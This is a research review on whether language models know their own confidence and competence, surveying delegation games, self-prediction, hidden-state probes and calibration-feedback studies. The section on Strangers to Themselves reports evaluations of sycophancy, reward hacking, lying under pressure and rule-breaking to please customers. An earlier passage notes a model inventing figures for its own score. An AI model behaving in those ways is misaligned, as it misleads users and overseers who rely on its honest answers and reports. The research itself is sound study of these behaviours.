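Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* adapts a method from animal research to test whether models act on their confidence.

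In the Delegate Game, the prompt shows a model 50 earlier questions, its own answers to them, and marks for a teammate's answers. The model then answers each new question itself or delegates it to the teammate, trying to maximize the team's score. The questions were graduate-level science problems from GPQA and short factual questions from SimpleQA, each in multiple-choice and open versions. Each model had already answered the questions in an ordinary test, which showed which ones it tended to get right.

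A model could delegate sensibly just by noticing that a question looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for the question's topic, length, proportion of non-letter characters and, for GPQA, difficulty as rated by people. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the highest partial correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether it had been right beforehand was 0.3 among 17 models. Few models showed a significant relationship on all four sets of questions, though newer ones generally did better.

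Whether an answer is right is only a rough indication of how sure the model was. For models that disclose token probabilities, Ackerman used the entropy of the earlier answer, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the options:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is 2 bits when four options are equally likely, and about 0.24 bits when one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. The relationship was weaker but generally remained in a version where the model only chose whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again before answering. This makes it less likely that the model was just delegating whenever no answer was more probable than the word for "delegate".

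Superficial signs of difficulty were often as predictive of delegation as entropy or correctness, but they could mislead. Several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those. The models' confidence also varied. When they chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their earlier ones.

Almost all the models delegated more to a teammate with a better record. But some rarely delegated even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly, and OpenAI's models were nearly always too inclined to answer themselves. Grok 3 was too inclined to delegate. In one case it delegated even though its explanation said the teammate had got only 5 of 50 questions right. Claude Opus 4.1's explanations were fairly accurate about its teammate's score but gave made-up figures for its own, such as 22%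 in one and 64% in another.

A team that delegates well can score higher than either of its members. If a model and its teammate would each get 60% right, and the model hands over exactly the questions it would get wrong, the team could score 60% + 0.4 × 60% = 84%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the only model whose team outscored its better member on any set of questions, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

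The Delegate Game is better evidence that models act on their confidence than that their confidence reflects something an outsider couldn't know, because the study has no outside predictor for comparison. Its controls account for visible signs that a question is hard, but language models may also find the same questions hard for less visible reasons, such as relying on facts that rarely appear in their training data. Another model's entropy might therefore have predicted the same decisions equally well.

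### Changing an answer without seeing it

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the prompt repeats a question from the earlier test, tells the model that its answer was wrong and asks for a different one. The prompt doesn't include the earlier answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, telling the model only that the response had been "lost in transmission". The score is the increase in changed answers as a share of the largest possible increase. If a model changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 50% in the game, it scores 30/80, or 0.375. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

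The models might have changed their answers without anticipating what they would originally have said, by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or becoming less consistent. If a model chose at random, it would perform at chance on questions it had previously got wrong. If it picked implausible options, it would not favour its previous second choice. If it became less consistent, its entropy would rise. None of these explanations fits the way GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini raised their change rates on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

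This shows some ability to anticipate an answer, which is different from judging whether the answer is right. The models that did well on this test weren't always the ones that did well at delegating. This test also lacks a comparison with an outsider. If most models tend to choose the same wrong option, a model can avoid its earlier answer by avoiding the option that any of them would be likely to choose.

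### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues compared a model's predictions about itself with those of an outsider, a second model. They trained the first model to predict simple properties of its own responses, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even, without writing any reasoning first. They then trained the second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both models then predicted the first model's behaviour on new sets of tasks.

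Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%), so general ability can't explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it about the change. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

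Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates its response and then reads off the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. It also limits what we can conclude about confidence from the result, because a model that would answer "Canberra" can work out that the second letter is "a" without knowing whether Canberra is the right answer.

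The advantage also disappeared when the question was more closely related to confidence: whether a model would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object that Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar the models were, which matters because a model is always most similar to itself. They also note that the models needed special training before they showed much of an advantage.

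The researchers tested 21 open models without extra training, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. In one experiment, they measured which of two sentences with slightly different grammar each model gave a higher probability. They then asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable. If a model has privileged access to its own knowledge of grammar, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model. The most similar models in the study differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

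Models' replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but comparing a model with itself gave no extra advantage. The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result for Wikipedia text, news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

This is good evidence against privileged access to grammatical judgements in these models, but comparing nearly identical models is a demanding test. If two models have almost the same probabilities, almost anything one could know about itself is also true of the other. Song and colleagues also accept that larger or closed models might behave differently. Their objection to Binder and colleagues is partly about what should count as introspection. Asking Llama would still be a better way to predict its next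 answer than asking GPT-4o, even if Llama would give the same prediction for anyone else.

Later studies are also divided. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) used tasks on which models' responses differ, such as predicting a particular word of a response. Without special training, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them. The comparison doesn't control for similarity, so Song and colleagues' objection also applies. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Qwen 3 models' explanations of their own answers scored 34.2% on a measure of how much an explanation helps predict a model's behaviour. Explanations from models in other families that had given the same answers scored 31.2%.

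Two other studies found that models had no clear advantage over outsiders in predicting how changing a prompt would affect the models' behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict themselves and each other, and the other model's predictions were as good as the model's own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested a wider range of predictions, including how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. Training improved the predictions overall, but tests across models suggested that privileged access wasn't consistently the reason. Even strong models could miss simple effects. For example, adding a misleading statement to a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, but the model predicted that its answer would stay the same.

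### Looking where models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's hidden states, recorded as it read a question, whether it would answer correctly. They trained other classifiers to predict the same model's correctness from a different model's hidden states. Over whole sets of questions, the model's own hidden states had no reliable advantage. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that models predict their own correctness no better than an unrelated model does.

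But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success will usually predict the other's. The researchers therefore trained the classifiers on all the questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table shows the AUROC from the model's own hidden states minus the best AUROC from another model's, so a positive number means the model's own hidden states were the better predictor.

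| Model | TriviaQA: all questions | TriviaQA: disagreements | MATH: disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

All four advantages on the TriviaQA disagreements are statistically significant but small. The advantage on factual questions grew from the early to the later layers, which fits the idea that it depends on whether the model has retrieved a particular fact. On maths, another model's hidden states did as well as the model's own or better. Two models may have learned different facts, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem itself.

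Testing only on questions where the models disagree makes the outsider look worse than it would on ordinary questions. In the example with models A and B, B's self-knowledge gave it an AUROC of zero when predicting whether A's answers to these questions were correct, because B succeeded exactly where A failed. Any private information in the outsider's hidden states about its own correctness would likewise lower its score. The resulting gap would still be evidence that models have private information, but it would overstate how much a model's own information helps.

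Failing to find self-knowledge is weak evidence that models lack it if little about their performance is specific to each model. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates that only about 4% of the reliable variation in models' success across academic subjects is specific to the model, compared with up to 97% for some kinds of behaviour in tasks where models act as agents. Moran and Whiting used individual questions, which leave more room for differences because one model can know a fact that another equally good model doesn't.

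Moran and Whiting's result on factual questions is compatible with Ashuach and colleagues' because a model's hidden states can contain a little information about its own knowledge that is missing from its yes-or-no answers.

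## Whether a record of past successes and failures in the prompt helps

Suppose a programmer expects to solve 80% of the tasks she is given, and holds this belief about as firmly as if she had already solved 8 out of 10. She then tries eight more and solves four. A sensible way to update is to pool the two sets of results:

$$\frac{8+4}{10+8}=\frac{12}{18}\approx 0.67$$

Her estimate should fall from 80% to 67%, rather than to the 50% she has just scored, because eight attempts are not many. If her belief were as firm as 80 successes in 100 attempts would justify, the same results would lower her estimate only to 84/108, or 78%. Someone who is still somewhat overconfident after a few failures may therefore be learning at a reasonable rate.

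If all four failures involved dates and all four successes involved text, she could also update separately for each kind of task. Her estimate would rise to 12/14 (86%) for text and fall to 8/14 (57%) for dates. Learning her overall success rate improves her calibration but lowers every estimate together, so it doesn't change which tasks she is more confident about. Her discrimination improves when she learns which tasks she fails, but this is harder because she has only four results of each kind and has to work out that dates are what matters.

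A language model can be given the same record in its prompt. An outsider can use the record too, so it tests the model's self-knowledge only if it improves the model's judgement of its own answers more than it improves the outsider's judgement of them.

### Coding contracts worth a dollar

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) first measured confidence without a record of past results. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and attempted the tasks separately. Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Most models were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, as measured by AUROC. More capable Claude models were less overconfident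 and tended to make this distinction better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

The second experiment added a record. A model received nine offers of work, one after another, each for a single coding task. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for an incorrect one. Earlier offers, decisions, solutions and results all stayed in the prompt. For each new offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. With a probability of success $p$, the expected profit from accepting is

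$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above one half. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them on average. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, and neither would declining everything. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per offer.

Barkan and colleagues tested all 512 possible sequences of nine tasks, each either solvable or unsolvable. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts as it gained experience, falling to about half by the fifth offer. Its profits rose, but its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its confidence or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but their AUROC improved only slightly. Several smaller models got worse at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

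A model can earn more without discriminating better if it was already able to rank the tasks but was accepting too many of them. Suppose a model rates 100 contracts as follows:

| Stated confidence | Tasks it can solve | Tasks it can't solve | Profit from accepting them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 15 | $20 |
| 70% | 15 | 35 | −$20 |

If the model accepts every contract it rates above 50%, it takes all 100 and earns nothing. If seeing a few failures in the prompt leads it to accept only the contracts it rates at 90%, it earns $20. Its AUROC is 0.70 in both cases. Greater caution raises its earnings only because it ranks the contracts better than chance. A model that picked 50 contracts at random would, on average, solve 25, fail 25 and earn nothing.

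Every model's average estimate stayed above 50% after eight offers. The updating example shows that this isn't necessarily a mistake after so few results. The models learned the outcomes only of contracts they accepted, so any that declined some had fewer than eight results. But a model like GPT-4.1, which hardly lowered its estimates, would need a very firm prior belief to justify them.

Many large models cut the number of contracts they accepted by much more than they cut their stated confidence. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. They found that each model's decisions closely followed a threshold, which could vary with its profits so far. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive. If $u(w)$ is the value that the model places on having $w$ dollars, then

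$$p\,u(w+1)+(1-p)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

A threshold of 80% means that gaining a dollar is worth only a quarter as much as avoiding the loss of one. The researchers conclude that the models made approximately rational decisions, given their inflated estimates.

Another possible explanation is that the model has learned from its failures that its "80%" means about 50%. It should then refuse contracts it rates below 80%, even if it is indifferent to risk. These explanations are hard to tell apart with this data. Part of the rationality check also could not fail, because the equation makes the calculated values rise with wealth for any threshold between 0% and 100%. The consistent thresholds are better evidence that stated confidence is connected to decisions. However, the model wrote its estimate just before its decision in the same reply, which may have made the two agree more.

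Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about learning from this experiment. First, the prompt stated that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident" and that the model should be more judicious in future, so some of the change may come from following this instruction. Second, the solvable tasks came from 271 that every model in the original group had solved, and the unsolvable ones from 193 that none had. This made the sequences comparable across models but excluded tasks that only some of them had solved. A model could make every decision correctly by predicting which tasks are hard for models in general, so the experiment can't test whether it learned about its own strengths.

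The researchers switched off reasoning in both experiments so that a model couldn't solve a task in its hidden reasoning before estimating whether it could solve it. Reasoning models might learn more from the same record if they could think about it before making an estimate.

### Confidence during a long task

On a task with many steps, the model builds up a different kind of record, of what it has tried so far and what happened. Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each requiring a model to fix a real problem in a software project. Ten models could each make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. They estimated their chance of success after every call and again after submitting their work. This time, some of the models were allowed to reason.

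Most models' estimates did not improve as they became familiar with a task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model on these tasks, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after submission than after the first step. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

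The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, then fell below its starting value. The models quickly became confident on the tasks they would eventually solve, which helped separate successes from failures. Then their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they would fail, and the difference in confidence shrank. Several of the models recovered much of the lost AUROC when asked to reflect on the finished work.

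Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that confidence moved in the opposite direction. They had a model judge attempts by the same model at 100 harder software tasks, when each attempt was 25%, 50% and 75% complete.

| Model | Success rate | Mean estimate at 25% | Mean estimate at 75% | AUROC at 25% | AUROC at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
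| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate came much closer to its success rate, but the model was still barely better than chance at predicting which attempts would succeed. Confidence fell about equally in successful and unsuccessful attempts. Claude's fell slightly more in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points), when it should have fallen less. Gemini discriminated better later on, but its AUROC is imprecise because it had only 22 successes.

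It isn't clear why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. The studies used different models, tasks and prompts. Kaddour and colleagues asked the judge to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. In both studies, average confidence could change a lot without the model getting better at recognising failure.

One reason may be that models misread their own progress. A half-finished task doesn't come with a clear verdict, as the contracts did. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on household tasks in a simulated building. At each step, a model saw an image and a written description of its surroundings, reported whether its last action had made progress, and predicted which parts of the task it would complete. The researchers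 sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier work, for example by making the model drop an object.

The models at first predicted almost complete success. All eight judged the outcome more accurately at the end, but they still overestimated how much they had done. In five models, confidence separated correct judgements of the outcome from incorrect ones better at the end than at the start, and in the other three it did so worse.

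Models often reported progress when nothing had changed. In one case, a model dropped a piece of bread, saw that its hand was empty and concluded that it had eaten the bread, which was visible on the floor. When a model kept the same prediction after a false report of progress, its confidence rose on average, though by less than after real progress. When it changed its prediction, the amount it expected to complete rose by an average of 31 percentage points, and the prediction's accuracy fell by 27.

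### A model's own record and an outside reader

*Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, tests whether a model has an advantage in reading its own record, which none of the experiments above tested. It compares models' predictions about their behaviour with what they do. The study used nine models and ran three of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 versions.

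Most of the nine evaluations measure conduct, such as giving up a right answer when the user objects (sycophancy), choosing an answer the model judges to be wrong because it earns more points (reward hacking), lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules to please a customer, and treating people differently by race, sex or age. Only one measures accuracy. Each evaluation is divided into conditions, such as academic subjects, and the model predicts a rate for each condition. The main score is the correlation between predicted and actual rates. It measures how well the model predicts which conditions have higher rates, but not whether its predictions are too high or too low overall.

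Models predicted their own behaviour from a short description of the situation, their measured rates in other conditions, or the exact questions in the evaluation. An outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, also read each model's record and made the same predictions. As a control, models predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do. The last row uses the average behaviour of the other models, without asking any model for a prediction.

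| Information | Prediction | Average correlation | Accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Model about itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Description | Model about AI in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Model's record | Model about itself | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Model's record | Analyst about the model | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Exact questions | Model about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Exact questions | Model about AI in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
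| Other models' behaviour | Average of their measured rates | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The record helped, but it helped the analyst more than it helped the model whose past results it described. The difference was about 0.10, with an uncertainty range of 0.02 to 0.19. The averages for predictions based on the record cover eight of the nine evaluations, because the ninth had no earlier results to show.

The analyst might just be better at reading records, so Blandfort and Pawar had six models each read their own record and those of the other five, then predict how that model would behave in new conditions. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's. If models had useful private knowledge to combine with the record, they should have done better with their own. This is the most direct evidence in this section against the self-knowledge view, although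 it concerns how models behave more than whether their answers are correct.

The control supports the same conclusion. Given the exact questions, models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general. The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than either, with a correlation of 0.35. Models can often tell that a question invites a certain kind of behaviour, but this seems to be knowledge about AI systems in general rather than about themselves.

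A model's scores in some subjects barely helped it predict which other subjects it would score poorly in. Noise in the record may be part of the reason. With only 20 questions per subject, the score of a model that would get 80% right in the long run will typically be off by about 9 points. But other models' scores predicted the same results very well, so noise in the results being predicted can't be the main explanation. Seeing the exact questions helped much more than seeing the record. This fits the shared-difficulty view that models mostly judge difficulty by looking at the question.

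Asking models about themselves rather than AI in general did make their predictions more favourable. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI in general. With the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. Models also predicted higher accuracy for themselves than for AI in general, by 7 points with a description and 2 points with the exact questions. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, but the pattern is what we would expect if models tend to overrate themselves.

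However, models can rate themselves above AI in general and still underestimate themselves. Given a description, they predicted that they would be 8 points less accurate than they were, and that AI in general would do even worse. Asking about AI in general can also give a less accurate estimate of a model's own behavior. On reward hacking, models given a description predicted a rate for AI in general that was 31 points above their own actual rate, while their predictions for themselves were only 2 points too low.

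### Feedback on earlier confidence reports

A record of right and wrong answers leaves the model to work out whether its confidence was too high. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, tried a record that shows this directly. A model first answers 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, stating its confidence $c$ each time. With four options, its score for each answer is

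$$30\log_2(4c)\ \text{if right},\qquad 30\log_2\!\left(\frac{4(1-c)}{3}\right)\ \text{if wrong}$$

A guess at 25% confidence scores zero whether right or wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns only 5 points more than at 90%, but a wrong one loses 187. The rule is proper, like the Brier score, so stating your true confidence earns the most points on average. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns about 12 points on average, while stating 90% loses between one and two.

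The full history then goes into the prompt before each new question. For every round, it includes the model's answer, confidence and score, the correct answer, and an updated assessment such as "You are currently overconfident." The prompt also includes instructions to learn from this feedback and think step by step before answering.

Fang and colleagues tested four models on academic questions, trivia and school maths. They report that the method reduced ECE by 58%, but this combines the effects of the record and of step-by-step reasoning. Testing each separately gives a clearer picture:

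| Added to the prompt | Correct | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

About four fifths of the improvement in ECE came with reasoning alone. Much of this was due to better answers, because a model that is nearly always confident becomes better calibrated when more of its answers are right, even if its confidence stays the same. On the maths problems, for example, reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 13% to 85%, and its ECE fell from 0.833 to 0.133. With the record alone, its accuracy hardly changed and its ECE was still 0.770.

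When the models were already reasoning, adding the record reduced ECE from 0.166 to 0.130 but also lowered AUROC from 0.692 to 0.677. AUROC fell in three of the four models. The record therefore brought overall confidence closer to actual accuracy but did not improve how well confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

Without reasoning, the results were more mixed. The record raised AUROC in Gemma-3-27B (from 0.558 to 0.651) and Llama-3.1-8B (from 0.565 to 0.606), but lowered it in o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B. The two models that improved had started close to chance, possibly because they gave nearly every answer the same high confidence. The record may have led them to use more of the scale.

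A record of ten rounds often worked about as well as one of 50, and 100 rounds made Llama's calibration worse on the academic questions. We would expect this if models mainly learn that they are overconfident, since that takes only a few examples. People in calibration training also made nearly all their improvement after just one round of feedback.

The exact scores seem to matter little. Fang and colleagues also tried a rule that adds $c-\tfrac14$ for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. This rule isn't proper, though they describe it as such. Like a penalty based on the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, it rewards claiming as much confidence as possible whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. It still improved calibration almost as much as the proper rule, with an average difference in ECE of only 0.011. The models were probably responding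 to the list of mistakes or the repeated verdict that they were overconfident, not working out which reports would earn the most points. Giving a model another model's record, or just one sentence telling it to lower its confidence, would help test this.

Labelled examples are less useful if they leave out the model's own performance. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) reports that adding more labelled examples to a prompt usually makes a model's answers more accurate but does not significantly improve its calibration. The examples give the right answers but don't show which ones the model would have got wrong. Xiao and colleagues also tested examples that include whether past answers were correct, as an alternative to training. The 2026 paper instead corrects the calibration with a small separate program, which uses the model's predictions on the labelled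 examples to estimate how likely its next answer is to be right.

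## What models learn when trained on records of right and wrong answers

A few dozen past results in a prompt can show a model that it is overconfident, but they do little to show it which questions it will get wrong. Training can use thousands of results. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A model, called the target here, answers several thousand questions.
2. A person or program with the answer key marks each answer right or wrong.
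3. A second model, the predictor, reads each question, usually with the target's answer. Training adjusts the predictor's parameters so that it gives the correct mark a higher probability.
4. The predictor then estimates the chance that the target is right on new questions.

The predictor, the model trained to judge whether a target model's answers are correct, can start as a copy of the target, as it did when Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict their own success. Researchers can also start with an unrelated model to test whether using a copy of the target improves the predictions.

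Xiao and colleagues used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The target models wrote free-form responses averaging about 200 tokens, which another model marked using the answer key. Each training example contained a question, the target's name, its response, and "yes" or "no" for whether the response was correct. The researchers trained a predictor on about 10,000 of these examples and tested it on about 3,500 other questions. The predictor's confidence was the probability it gave to "yes".

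### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

In the main comparison, two large models each learned to predict whether its own responses and the other model's were correct. One version of each predictor received only the question, and another also received the response.

| Predictor | Target | Question only: correct predictions | Question only: AUROC | With response: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
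| Llama3-70B | Itself | 77.6% | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 83.1% | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 0.784 |

The percentage of correct predictions can be high even when a predictor can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting that every answer will be correct would be right about 78% of the time. AUROC is a better test because making that prediction with the same confidence every time would score 0.5, which is chance level.

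When the predictors saw only the question, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness about as well as Llama did. Qwen predicted its own correctness somewhat better than Llama predicted it, which could mean that Qwen has some self-knowledge or that it is a better predictor in general. Averaging over both targets cancels any difference in general predictive skill, and gives 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for cross-prediction. Self-prediction also has the higher average in two pairs of smaller models, but by less than 0.01. Differences this small could be due to chance, though they are compatible with the slight advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found in models' hidden states on factual questions.

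When the predictors also saw the response, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. Another possible reason is that a model judging its own mistake often still holds the false belief that caused it, while a different model may not share that belief. Without training, Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.587 on its own answers and between 0.633 and 0.736 on those of four other models.

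### One predictor for eight models

Xiao and colleagues then trained a single predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.825 for predictors each trained on one model's record. It did better on all eight models, including Qwen3-8B (0.867, against 0.835 for the version trained only on Qwen3-8B's record).

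Part of this advantage comes from having eight times as many examples. When the researchers trained both kinds of predictor until they stopped improving, the difference in AUROC for one target, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 0.033 to 0.018. The target's name also made little difference to the predictor. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of what the predictor learned must apply to language models in general.

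To find out where the predictions come from, the researchers varied what the predictors saw. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B's answers:

| Predictor sees | One model's record: correct predictions | AUROC | Eight models' records: correct predictions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.4% | 0.735 | 72.0% | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 74.5% | 0.810 | 78.9% | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 79.2% | 0.857 | 82.0% | 0.890 |

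A predictor given the question alone can learn only which kinds of question the target tends to get wrong. If it is also given the chosen option, it can compare that answer with its own knowledge of the subject. Its predictions improve further when it is given the full response, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". But many responses also contained reasoning, especially in mathematics, so the predictor may have relied on faulty steps as well as hesitant wording.

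The eight-model predictor transferred well to models whose answers were not in its training data. On Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. On Qwen3-32B, its AUROC was practically equal to that of a predictor trained on Qwen3-32B's own record.

Transfer to new questions was less complete. A predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers to TriviaQA questions as well as one trained on TriviaQA (0.896 versus 0.895), but its confidence was less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.105 versus 0.023. Adjusting its confidence with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

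Xiao and colleagues also tried putting records in the prompt instead of training on them. For each new answer, they retrieved the five most similar past questions, with the target's responses and marks, and asked a model that hadn't been trained on the records how confident it was that the new answer was correct.

| Judge | Questions | Target | AUROC without examples | AUROC with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
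| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.805 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | Gemma3-27B | 0.738 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-32B | MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.833 | 0.862 |
| Qwen3-32B | MMLU | Gemma3-27B | 0.725 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | Gemma3-27B | 0.687 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-32B | TriviaQA | Gemma3-27B | 0.747 | 0.785 |

The researchers conclude from the MMLU results that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from the examples. But the smaller model benefited on TriviaQA, so that level must depend on the questions. Relevant examples may help more than the general records in the previous section because they show how the target did on similar questions. Even so, the larger model with examples ranked MMLU answers worse than the trained 8-billion-parameter predictor.

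### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency on unfamiliar ones

A model trained on a record of its own right and wrong answers might learn which topics it is good at, or it might learn to detect how settled its answer to a given question is. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to distinguish the two. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, without writing out any reasoning. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. They held out whole categories, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, for testing.

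A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the correct option. Its output consistency was how strongly its probabilities concentrated on one option, right or wrong:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log_2 M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's answer in bits and $M$ is the number of options.

Suppose a model must choose the capital of Australia from Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. It gives Sydney a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, so it picks the same wrong option almost every time. The entropy is about 0.24 bits, so the consistency is 1 − 0.24/2 = 0.88, but the accuracy is 0.01.

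| Model's answer | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on Canberra, 1% on each other city | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on Sydney, 1% on each other city | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each city | 0.25 | 0 |

Confidence that rises with consistency is useful in the first and third rows but badly wrong in the second. If a model usually settles on the right answer, the case in the second row is rare and consistency is a good guide to accuracy.

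Before training, the confidence percentages that the models wrote were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on the test categories, but confidence was measured differently. It came from a simple formula applied to the model's hidden states, and training adjusted the formula together with the model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reading the hidden states, which can contain information missing from the written percentage.

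Whether the model's confidence after training tracked consistency or accuracy more closely depended on the subject. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its confidence on new medical topics correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was often high on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. In arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

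Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplications, and the models had trained on easy additions and harder multiplications. The medical test covered different specialities from the training data. When models trained on arithmetic faced academic or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The further a question was from the training data, the closer confidence came to consistency, with a correlation of 0.49.

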